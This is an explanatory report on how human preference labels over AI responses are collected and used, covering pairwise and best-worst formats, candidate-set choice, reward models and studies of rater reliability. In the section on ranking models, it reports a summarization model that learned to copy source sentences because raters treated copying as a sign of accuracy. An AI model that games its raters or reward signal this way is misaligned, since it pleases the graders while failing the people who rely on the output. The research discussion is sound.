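# Collecting human preference labels over AI responses: pairwise choices, best-worst choices and raters' written reasons

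## What preference labels are and what they are used for

A human preference label records a person's judgment that one AI response is better than another response to the same prompt. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers to train models, to decide which of two models is better, and sometimes to find out how the public wants a model to behave. This report uses "rater" for anyone who makes these judgments, though the literature also uses terms such as "annotator", "labeler" and "crowd worker".

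### An example task

Suppose someone sends a model this prompt, meaning the text that the model has to answer: "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuff marks on the wall. What can I do?" A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a developer can run it on the same prompt several times and get a different answer each time. Each of those answers is a sampled response. Four of them might look like this:

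- **A** is two short paragraphs. It explains that scuffs often count as ordinary wear, suggests asking the landlord for a written list of deductions, and asks where the tenant lives.
- **B** gives the same advice over a page and a half, with six headings, a template letter and notes on the rules in several countries.
- **C** is two sentences long and recommends contacting a tenants' association.
- **D** states that landlords everywhere must return a deposit within seven days or pay double, which is false.

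The four responses make up a candidate set, which is the set of responses to one prompt that a rater sees together. The rater marks A as best and D as worst, then writes, "A tells me what to do first, and D sounds made up."

A developer could have asked for the judgment in other forms, and each leaves a different record.

| Record | What the rater gives | In the deposit task |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label | The better of two responses | A over D |
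| Best-worst label | The best and the worst of three or more | A best, D worst |
| Full ranking | An order for the whole candidate set | A, B, C, D |
| Rating | A grade for a single response | A gets 6 out of 7 |
| Written reason | An explanation in the rater's own words | "A tells me what to do first, and D sounds made up" |

If a rater picks A as the best of four responses and D as the worst, this best-worst label gives five of the six possible pairwise labels. The rater prefers A to B, C and D, and prefers both B and C to D. Only the order of B and C is unknown. The written reason adds the rater's own explanation of the choice, though it is doubtful how accurately such explanations describe what caused it.

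The rater wrote "tells me" but is not the tenant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that raters usually did not write the prompts behind the responses they judge, so they may misjudge what the user wanted.

### From labels to a trained model

Most of the interest in these labels comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score for each attempt and shifts toward whatever scores highly. Paying people to score every attempt a language model makes in training is impractical, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the scores.

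Ouyang and colleagues used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses at a time for about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs and used them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other one, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the chance of a preference to the difference between the two scores.

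Raters take no part in the last step. The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model has learned only from the kind of text raters saw, and its scores become unreliable on other kinds.

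In the deposit task, the reward model receives only "A over B", without the rater's reasons. The rater could have preferred A because it was shorter, because it had no headings, or because it asked where the tenant lives. Distinguishing these reasons takes many labels on many prompts, and may be impossible for features that always occur together.

The method still worked well. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, which they do not equate with human values at large.

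Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, depend just as much on the labels but use them to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

### Ranking models and consulting the public

The 85% figure is an example of the second use, ranking models. A developer shows raters responses from two models to the same prompts and counts how often they prefer each model's response. Ouyang and colleagues compared most of their models against a common baseline, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. They told raters producing training data to put helpfulness to the user first, but told raters in the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a rater who followed both sets of instructions could give opposite labels to the same pair.

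A further problem with ranking a model using the raters who trained it is that a win shows the model has learned to please those raters, but not that their choices track what the developer cares about. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calls this "perilous". After training on 60,000 labels, the paper's summarization model mostly copied whole sentences from the source article. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some raters seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Raters significantly preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written, but not to a baseline that reproduces the article's first three sentences, so the win over human-written summaries looks much less impressive.

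The third use is consulting people about how AI models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each prompt and explain their rankings. The prompts covered matters on which reasonable people might want different things. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside, without taking the final proposals back to the participants.

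A rater's role differs across these uses, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. A rater may instead supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or raters may have some authority over the outcome because they represent the people it affects, whether or not they are "correct".

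If the mark against D is meant as evidence that D is false, it matters whether the rater knows any tenancy law, and "sounds made up" suggests a guess. Treating the mark as an exercise of authority would be out of place, because a vote cannot settle what the law says, though it might reasonably settle whether an assistant should answer briefly like A or thoroughly like B. The participants in OpenAI's consultation supplied evidence about public opinion but had little authority, since the company kept the final decision. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English skewed the sample.

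### Where the method came from

In 1927, long before language models, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to turn people's comparisons into measurements. If people call one weight heavier than a second 90% of the time and heavier than a third 60% of the time, those frequencies are enough to place all three on a scale, even though nobody assigned a number to any of them. Thurstone applied the idea to attitudes and values as well as physical sensations.

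Best-worst labels came sixty years later. In *Introduction and overview of the book*, Louviere recalls wondering in 1987, while at the University of Alberta, what he could learn by asking people for their bottom choice in a set as well as their top one. When Tulin Erdem, a doctoral student, tried the first task and asked how it worked, Louviere didn't know, but he thought the extra information might be useful. The first published application, with Adam Finn in 1992, measured public concern about food safety. Marketing journals rejected several further papers during the 1990s, and the method spread through market research and health economics only in the following decade. *Best-Worst Scaling*, by Louviere, Flynn and Marley, defines the method as an extension of paired comparison to larger sets.

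In the deposit task, a rater who marks only A as best leaves B, C and D tied, so the false answer looks no worse than the long one. Also asking which answer is worst separates the false answer from the long one and requires no extra reading. These choices don't show whether any of the four answers is good enough to send to a user because, as Louviere warns, the best option in a set need not be an acceptable one.

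Modern AI training first used human comparisons on video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behavior. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers while training an agent to maximize the reward it predicted. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify in a formula.

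Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models two years later. Their raters picked the best of four pieces of text but did not mark the worst. Showing four options instead of two made better use of raters' time, because they had to read and understand the prompt only once to compare all four.

Both teams chose comparisons over numerical scores for similar reasons. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what they preferred. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute score. This is less evidence than one might expect for such a widespread practice, because the second finding comes from early experiments that the paper mentions in a footnote.

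### Human labels in 2026

Developers now have other ways to reward a model for a good response. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a response. A rubric for the deposit prompt might give a point for asking where the tenant lives. An automatically checkable reward comes from a program, such as one that runs a model's code against tests or checks its answer to a math problem against the known solution. An AI judge is a model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. Of these, only the checkable reward can't be used for the deposit prompt, because no program can verify that A is better than B.

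Human choices are still used alongside them. In the introduction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models by "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also writes that the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant whose behavior fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. In Coyne's terms, the raters are therefore probably closer to extending the company's judgment than to exercising their own. The introduction gives no figures for this, so it is good evidence that the labels are still in use, but not of how much they weigh against other signals.

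Human labels can also influence some of the methods that might replace them. The AI ranker in the 2025 consultation was instructed simply to apply the Model Spec, but it had already been trained on data related to human preferences, and OpenAI thinks this likely influenced how the ranker interpreted the document.

Rubrics need to be checked against people's judgments. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, built rubrics from criteria that participants in the same consultation had rated or written. To test whether the rubrics captured what people wanted, they had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual raters preferred the response with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rubrics ordered about three quarters of pairs the same way as the raters' average ranking. The team then used the rubrics to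 score five models of the GPT-5 family. Such rubrics can rank models without a rater present, but the evidence for trusting them is limited and comes from human rankings.

### Three assumptions behind the labels

A developer who treats labels as preferences makes three assumptions. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for RLHF, but they also apply, with small changes, when labels are used to rank models or consult the public.

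The first condition is that the rater has a preference. In the deposit task, a rater probably has one between A and D, since one answer is useful and the other invents a law, but is less likely to have one between B and C. A rater who has never thought about whether a long answer is better than a referral will still pick one if the task requires a choice, and might pick the other next week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many tasks with a clear difference in quality probably meet this condition, but they have doubts about questions that involve values or are new to the rater.

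The second assumption is that the rater's on-screen choice records the preference the developer wants to measure. A rater may care about accuracy and still choose response B because it looks thorough, or may take "better" to mean friendlier when the developer meant more correct.

The third is that combining several raters' labels recovers something they share. Suppose six raters out of ten prefer A to B. The other four may have been careless or may have wanted the template letter, but the majority label is the same in both cases.

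## Choosing which responses the rater compares

In the deposit task, all four responses assumed that the tenant should try to get the money back. A rater who would rather tell the tenant to repaint the wall, or to let a small sum go and keep the landlord as a reference, had no way to express that preference, and the label would still be "A best, D worst". Whoever chooses the responses therefore limits which preferences the labels can reveal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on serving people with differing values, similarly points out that respondents can't select a viewpoint that was never included in the set.

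### Where the responses come from

The responses usually come from running one model several times. A language model writes in small units called tokens. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favors the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it calculated. At a temperature *T*, the chance of picking a token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same answer.

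A developer can also draw the responses from several models to get more varied answers, but this may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give remarkably similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looked. The original work had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether the larger claim is true.

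The responses can also come from people instead of models. *CommunityBench* (2026) took its options from Reddit comments, choosing some popular and some unpopular ones with different emotional tones, and rejecting any comment too similar to one already in the set.

For preference labels, the responses need to differ in the ways that people's preferences differ. Answers can be worded very differently and still all give the same advice.

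### The Community Alignment study

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by giving the same prompts to people and to models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose the best of four responses.

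Most of the candidate sets varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Each of these sets held one response from each end of its scale, a balanced response, and the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers scored each choice from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular-rational or self-expression) and averaged the scores for each person.

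Next, 21 models answered the same prompts at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell on the scales. People in every country varied widely on both scales. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales.

That 41% probably overstates the mismatch. Participants picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India; random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the main analysis because the default usually resembled one end of the scale, which gave that end two options instead of one. Excluding them was reasonable, but it also removed evidence that many people like the default answer. With those choices included, scores shift toward self-expression, though a significant share of people in each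 country stay on the survival side. The individual scores are also noisy. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these two scales, so excluding default picks left a typical American with only five or six choices to determine both scores.

The findings about candidate sets don't depend on what participants chose. In 60 to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model included no traditional response, or no survival response. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not consistently produce more variety in values.

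### Asking for different answers

Repeated sampling produces each response separately, so the fourth can repeat the first. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They instruct one model to write all four responses at once: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then take the earlier responses into account as it writes the later ones. The share of sets covering traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share covering survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

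For example, when given the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o produced four separate samples that all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. But when the researchers asked for diverse values, one response offered to talk through the unfinished task, another suggested working on it for five minutes, and a third defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

To test whether this helps training, they built three versions of PRISM, an existing preference dataset, with the same prompts but different candidate sets. GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers one of the four values. The team trained Llama models on the resulting labels, and GPT-4o then judged how often the trained model expressed that value more than the original did. A result of 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results for the smaller Llama model with direct preference optimization:

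| Value the labels favored | One model, sampled repeatedly | 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model instructed to give responses with diverse values did better than 21 models without that instruction in 31 of 32 comparisons, across four training methods and two model sizes. Using GPT-4o both to label and to evaluate is less of a flaw than it seems, because the test is whether training can recover the labeler's preference, whatever it is. A more serious limitation is that the test measures values, which are what the instruction asks the model to vary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they did not show that the instruction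 helps with other kinds of preference.

The Community Alignment dataset, collected with this method, holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. In each comparison, a rater chose the best of four responses. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with a written reason. At least ten raters compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters were instructed to go by their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

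Responses that differ in values may still be alike in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the dataset to study whether raters reward responses for agreeing with the user. In the English portion, the chosen and rejected responses agreed with the user equally in 68% of pairs, so those pairs could not show whether raters favored agreement. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the response that agreed more about half the time, so they showed little preference for agreement.

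### How different the responses should be

If a rater has to choose between two of the "Of course!" replies, the choice will mostly be chance. The same can happen with responses that differ but are equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters in Malaysia could accept as many of three responses as they liked, and they accepted two or all three in 225 of 315 judgments. If they had been required to pick one, most of the labels would have recorded a choice among responses that the rater found acceptable.

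Very different responses have the opposite problem, because the choice between them is too easy. During training, Community Alignment raters were occasionally given attention tests, where one response might be the essay that the prompt requested and the others a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Almost any attentive person passes, so the test catches careless raters but isn't useful for learning about preferences. If a reward model already gives the essay a 99% chance of being chosen, training on that choice barely changes the model.

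He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, measured this trade-off. They had a language model grade responses from 0 to 9, built training sets that differed in the gap between the paired responses' grades, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each. Training on gaps of two or three points worked best, scoring an average of 1.29 points higher on a set of benchmarks than training on one-point gaps, and 5.42 higher than training on gaps of four or more. Response quality mattered even more. Training on pairs whose better response was graded at least 8 beat training on pairs whose better response was graded 6 or less by 9.35 points. In the deposit task, these results favor comparing A with a slightly worse answer over comparing it with D, which invents a law.

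### Letting an algorithm choose the comparisons

A developer with many responses and few raters can use active learning, in which an algorithm decides which comparisons to pay for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as choosing each comparison to improve the reward model as much as possible on a limited budget. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate how often to show each candidate set before collecting any labels. Their method gives more weight to sets with unusual features, which random selection would rarely pick.

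Recent work disagrees about which pairs are most informative. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favor likely near-ties. Suppose a reward model estimates that one response beats another by 2 points, give or take 1.5. The estimate is imprecise, but the winner is clear. If the estimate for a second pair is 0.3, give or take 0.6, either response could be better. Their algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the largest remainder, here the second one. In a simplified case with 100 unrelated pairs, one of them ten times closer than the rest, their formulas imply a need for labels on the order of 200, against 10,000 for a method that tries to measure every gap equally well. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

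Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got better results from the opposite policy. They collected answers from 30 models, predicted a score for each answer, and asked for labels on pairs whose predicted scores were far apart. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Algorithms that tended to pair two strong answers did worse than random selection.

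The two results are compatible because the goals differ. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so they collect labels where the order is in doubt. They also assume that every pair has a true winner, even when the two responses are close, which is doubtful when raters are happy with both. Melikidze and colleagues mostly care how well the final model performs, and for that a pair with a clear winner can be more useful than a near-tie that raters have settled.

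Choosing pairs with an algorithm may not be worthwhile when the candidates all come from a single model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, repeatedly sampled responses from the model they were training and compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm did little or nothing to increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was preventing some training runs of a weaker model from collapsing. The contrast with Melikidze and colleagues, who drew responses from 30 models, suggests that an algorithm helps more when the candidates are varied. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

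The three training experiments, by He, Melikidze and Oh and their colleagues, all used AI models in place of human raters. This makes large comparisons affordable, but the pairs that are difficult for an AI judge may differ from those that are difficult for people, so the best gap for human raters remains unknown. Extra computing time is also harder to justify when labels are nearly free than when raters earn $28 to $90 an hour, as they did for Community Alignment.

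### Answers the deployed model would never give

If the deployed model would always answer "can we chat?" with a cheerful yes, no user will receive a reminder about productivity or a suggestion to meditate. The developer might learn more by asking raters to compare different cheerful replies than by asking them to compare those two. A reward model trained on engineered responses may also be less reliable at scoring ordinary ones.

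Zhang and colleagues reply that the default behavior itself needs examining. Models can write the missing answers but rarely do so unprompted, and labels confined to the usual answers can't show that some users want something else. The researchers call learning diverse preferences an "intermediate step". They don't propose training a model toward every preference that turns up, and they leave open which ones a developer should serve. Their dataset also keeps one default answer in the first candidate set of each conversation, so raters can still prefer it to all the engineered ones.

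Some evidence supports mixing the two kinds. He and colleagues got their best results by pairing a response from the model in training with one from another model. But when the outside response was always the preferred one, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9, perhaps because the model learned to tell the sources apart instead of learning what made a response better. Engineered responses can be easy to recognize. One of Llama's replies about procrastination began with a statement that it came from someone who values productivity. A rater who agreed with the advice might still reject the reply for its awkward opening. For the final dataset, the researchers told Llama to leave out such openings.

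How much the objection matters depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to know which of two models people prefer should show raters what each model normally writes. For consulting the public, it makes more sense to show a range of positions, as OpenAI did by building candidate sets around different viewpoints. For training, a default answer alongside engineered alternatives looks like a sensible compromise, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it, because the varied sets in their training experiments contained only engineered responses.

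## The comparison screen: pairs, best and worst, rankings and ratings

After choosing the four deposit answers, the developer must decide how a rater will see them and which judgments the rater can record. One screen might show A and D side by side with a button under each. Another might show all four answers, each with its own slider. The same person could read the same answers on both screens and give conflicting labels, because each layout makes some mistakes more likely and others less likely.

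### Reading load and positions

More responses on a screen mean more reading, and raters don't read everything. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs, so raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three of the 300 raters judged each pair. Raters reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing, and they tended to skip the later parts of responses. Skipping is reasonable when one response is plainly bad, but a problem when the mistake comes late. If D had opened with sensible advice and put its invented seven-day rule in the last line, some raters would never have seen it.

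Raters who re-read the responses agreed with each other more. Longer reading times went with less agreement, which De Langis and colleagues take as a sign of uncertainty. Neither pattern shows that making raters re-read would improve the labels. A hard pair, for instance, may both slow raters down and make them disagree.

An average item in that study had a prompt of 84 words and two responses of about 136 words each. At those lengths, a screen with four responses would hold about 630 words, while showing the same four as six separate pairs would take more than 2,100. Showing four at once requires much less reading per comparison, which is why Ziegler and colleagues chose it. The saving depends on the rater still remembering A when they reach D, which becomes doubtful once answers run to a page and a half, as B does.

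Researchers usually replace model names with letters, since a rater who sees a famous name may judge the reputation instead of the answer. A rater who has used an assistant for months may still recognize it by its headings or usual opening.

Shuffling the positions deals with a different error, raters' bias toward one side of the screen. If a developer always puts the new model's response on the left and raters slightly favor the left, the new model will win more often than it should. Shuffling spreads the bias evenly over both models, so it averages out over many labels, even though individual raters may still favor one side. When several raters judge the same pair, the order also has to vary between them, or the majority label will be biased too.

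The size of this lean in practice is less clear. In *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023) repeated an experiment in which people compared computer-written summaries of basketball games. Like the original, their version kept each pair in a fixed order. Raters picked the first text 944 times (53%) and the second 841 times (47%). Once the team accounted for which system had produced each text, order made no significant difference. A lean of three points would seldom matter for a single label, but it could decide a close contest between two models, and shuffling the order takes almost no effort.

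### The question and the possible answers

A developer can define "better" or leave the definition to the rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about someone, left it to the rater. Raters picked the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions avoided suggesting that more personalized answers were better. This approach suits a study of what people want. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) needed a narrower definition. Its raters judged which of two answers to a coding request better suited a described user, and the instructions told them that correctness was not the criterion. Without that instruction, some raters would have judged the code and others the explanation, and their differing judgments would have looked like disagreement about the same question. Because raters were not judging correctness, a win in this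 study is not evidence that the code runs.

Raters in the same study answered nine questions about each pair: one on each of seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, then one on overall preference and one on confidence. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, asked five, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In the deposit task, separate questions would let a rater record that B follows the request more fully but A is still the better answer, whereas a single overall question would record only the preference for A.

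Even when raters answer a separate question about each quality, a good overall impression can raise all the scores. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had groups of 40 raters use different formats to score the readability and coherence of chatbot replies. On a six-point scale, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.1. When raters instead scored each reply against a reference answer worth 100 points, the correlation was 0.79, so the two scores gave the developer largely the same information. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters kept both scores close to the reference number.

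The options a rater can choose from matter as much as the question. If a rater likes responses B and C equally and the screen has only two buttons, the label records a preference that doesn't exist. A "tie" button prevents this, but it lets a tired rater avoid deciding. A tie is also ambiguous, since the two responses could be equally good or equally useless. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore offered "both are good" and "both are bad" as separate options.

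*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, has a similar option, "neither response is valid". Three to five people judge each pair, and a single vote for that option removes the pair. For each remaining pair, the dataset keeps the three judgments that agree most closely. This filters out careless raters, but also some careful raters with unusual views, so the published labels show more agreement than there was among all the raters.

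Many screens also have raters say how strongly they prefer a response, but a finer scale isn't always more informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered five steps, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the study tested its models only on the "much better" ones. This made the test cleaner but also easier, because the pairs that divide people are the most likely to be left out. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, has seven options, which allow even finer distinctions.

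The last element is the reason for the choice. De Langis and colleagues had raters choose first and then pick a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Answers from a list are easy to count, but a rater who liked A because it asks where the tenant lives would have to select "more helpful". Asking for the reason after the choice keeps it from influencing the choice, but also gives the rater a decision to defend. Asking for it first might make raters more careful, or it might push them toward whatever is easiest to explain. Someone who finds A more pleasant to read could choose B because "it has a template letter" is easier to write down. De Langis and colleagues used only one order, so their data can't show which effect is larger.

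### What each format records

These are the main formats applied to a candidate set of four:

| Format | Decisions | Pairs settled, out of six | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 | Anything about the other two responses |
| Best only | 1 | 3 | Any order among the three losers |
| Best and worst | 2 | 5 | The order of the middle two |
| Full ranking | 3 | 6 | How far apart the responses are |
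| Rating for each | 4 | Up to 6 | The order of responses with equal ratings |

The Community Alignment dataset used the second format. The fourth format takes three decisions if the rater picks the best response, then the worst, then orders the other two.

When a rater picks the best and worst of *K* responses, the best one beats the other *K* − 1 and the worst one loses to the other *K* − 1. Both counts include the pair made up of the best and the worst, so the label settles 2*K* − 3 of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. That is all three pairs with three responses, five of six with four, seven of ten with five, and only 15 of 36 with nine. The share falls as *K* grows because the label leaves every pair among the middle responses unordered, and those pairs make up more of the total.

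With four responses, a full ranking requires one more decision than choosing the best and worst, and it adds only the comparison between the two middle responses. That comparison is probably the least reliable of the six, since the rater has already judged neither response to be the best or the worst. Raters' choices there are often close to random, which is a reason to collect only the best and worst.

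Five pairs settled by one rater's choice of best and worst also give less information than five separate judgments. If the rater misses the invented law in D and picks D as the best response when it is the worst, three of the five labels are wrong. Five raters who each judged a different pair would not all make that mistake.

Some developers keep only the pair of best against worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. If every answer a model might give to a prompt were ranked from worst to best, the better of two random samples would sit on average at the 67th percentile and the worse at the 33rd. With four samples, the best and worst would sit at the 80th and 20th percentiles, and with nine at the 90th and 10th. A wide gap makes each label more informative, but ordinary answers from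 the middle of the ranking then hardly ever appear in the data, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between them.

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large candidate sets when labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating the responses is the bottleneck. They assume that whoever picks the best and worst responses never makes a mistake, which favors large sets, since picking the best of nine long answers is hard. Using all five pairs that a best-worst choice orders in a set of four avoids part of the problem, because the middle responses are still compared with both the best and the worst.

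### Best and worst against ratings

People have usually evaluated computer-written text by rating it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used ratings. But raters who think equally well of a text may score it differently, one giving it a 7 and another an 8, and some avoid the ends of the scale. Asking raters to choose the best and worst responses avoids both problems.

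Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested whether this makes a practical difference. They had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half the terms were single words and half were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". In the first version, 20 workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. In the second, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight different sets of four, and ten workers labeled each set, so both versions collected the same total number of labels. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

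To measure reliability, the researchers split the labels at random into two halves, ranked the terms from each half separately, and checked how closely the two rankings matched. They averaged the result over 100 splits. With all the data, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst labels and 0.95 for ratings. Ratings needed ten labels per term in each half, about 32,000 labels, to reach 0.95, while best-worst choices reached it with about 10,000.

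The saving looks smaller when measured by the rater's work. A best-worst label takes two decisions about four terms, and a rating takes one decision about one term. Those 10,000 best-worst labels took about 19,000 decisions, against 32,000 for the ratings. The workers also had to read more, about 38,000 terms counting repeats, against 32,000. Reading a single word takes almost no time, so best-worst labeling still has the advantage for this material. If the items were page-long answers, reading would take up most of the work and the advantage could disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the two methods on the number of labels and did not measure mental effort.

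A second difference from AI responses matters even more. Each term appeared in eight different sets, with different terms each time, which is how a method with only two picks per set can produce a fine-grained scale. A response to the deposit prompt can sensibly be compared only with other responses to that prompt. If there are four of them, there is only one possible set of four, and a single rater's label sorts them into just three levels. More raters can label the same set, but each response is still compared with the same three others.

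One result suggests that best-worst labelling could help with more complicated text. For positive phrases that contain a negation, like "nothing wrong", the correlation between the two halves of the ratings was only 0.17, compared with 0.79 for best-worst labels. But there were only 83 such phrases, and a two-word phrase is much simpler than a page of advice about tenancy law.

### Longer texts

The results for longer texts are mixed. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on news summaries. Raters read an article and four summaries of it, each by a different model, then either rated each summary's factual accuracy from 1 to 5 or picked the most and the least accurate. The test used 100 articles from each of two collections, with three raters per article.

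In the first collection, CNN/DailyMail, most summaries were accurate and most ratings were 4 or 5. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' average scores for the four models had a correlation of only 0.46 when they used ratings, but 0.88 when they used best-worst labels. In the second collection, XSum, the summaries varied much more in quality, and ratings did slightly better than best-worst labels, 0.93 against 0.90. With only four models, these correlations can vary a good deal by chance, but it is plausible that when everything seems to deserve a 5, a forced choice brings out differences that a rating scale hides. Several answers sampled from one strong model probably resemble the CNN/DailyMail summaries more than the XSum ones.

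Tang and colleagues also added a question asking raters to score, on a three-point scale, how much better the best summary was than the worst. Reliability rose in both collections, to 0.92 and 0.93. This is some evidence for asking about strength of preference, at least between the best and worst items, where raters are likely to be surest. Agreement about individual summaries stayed low under every method, never exceeding 0.31 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

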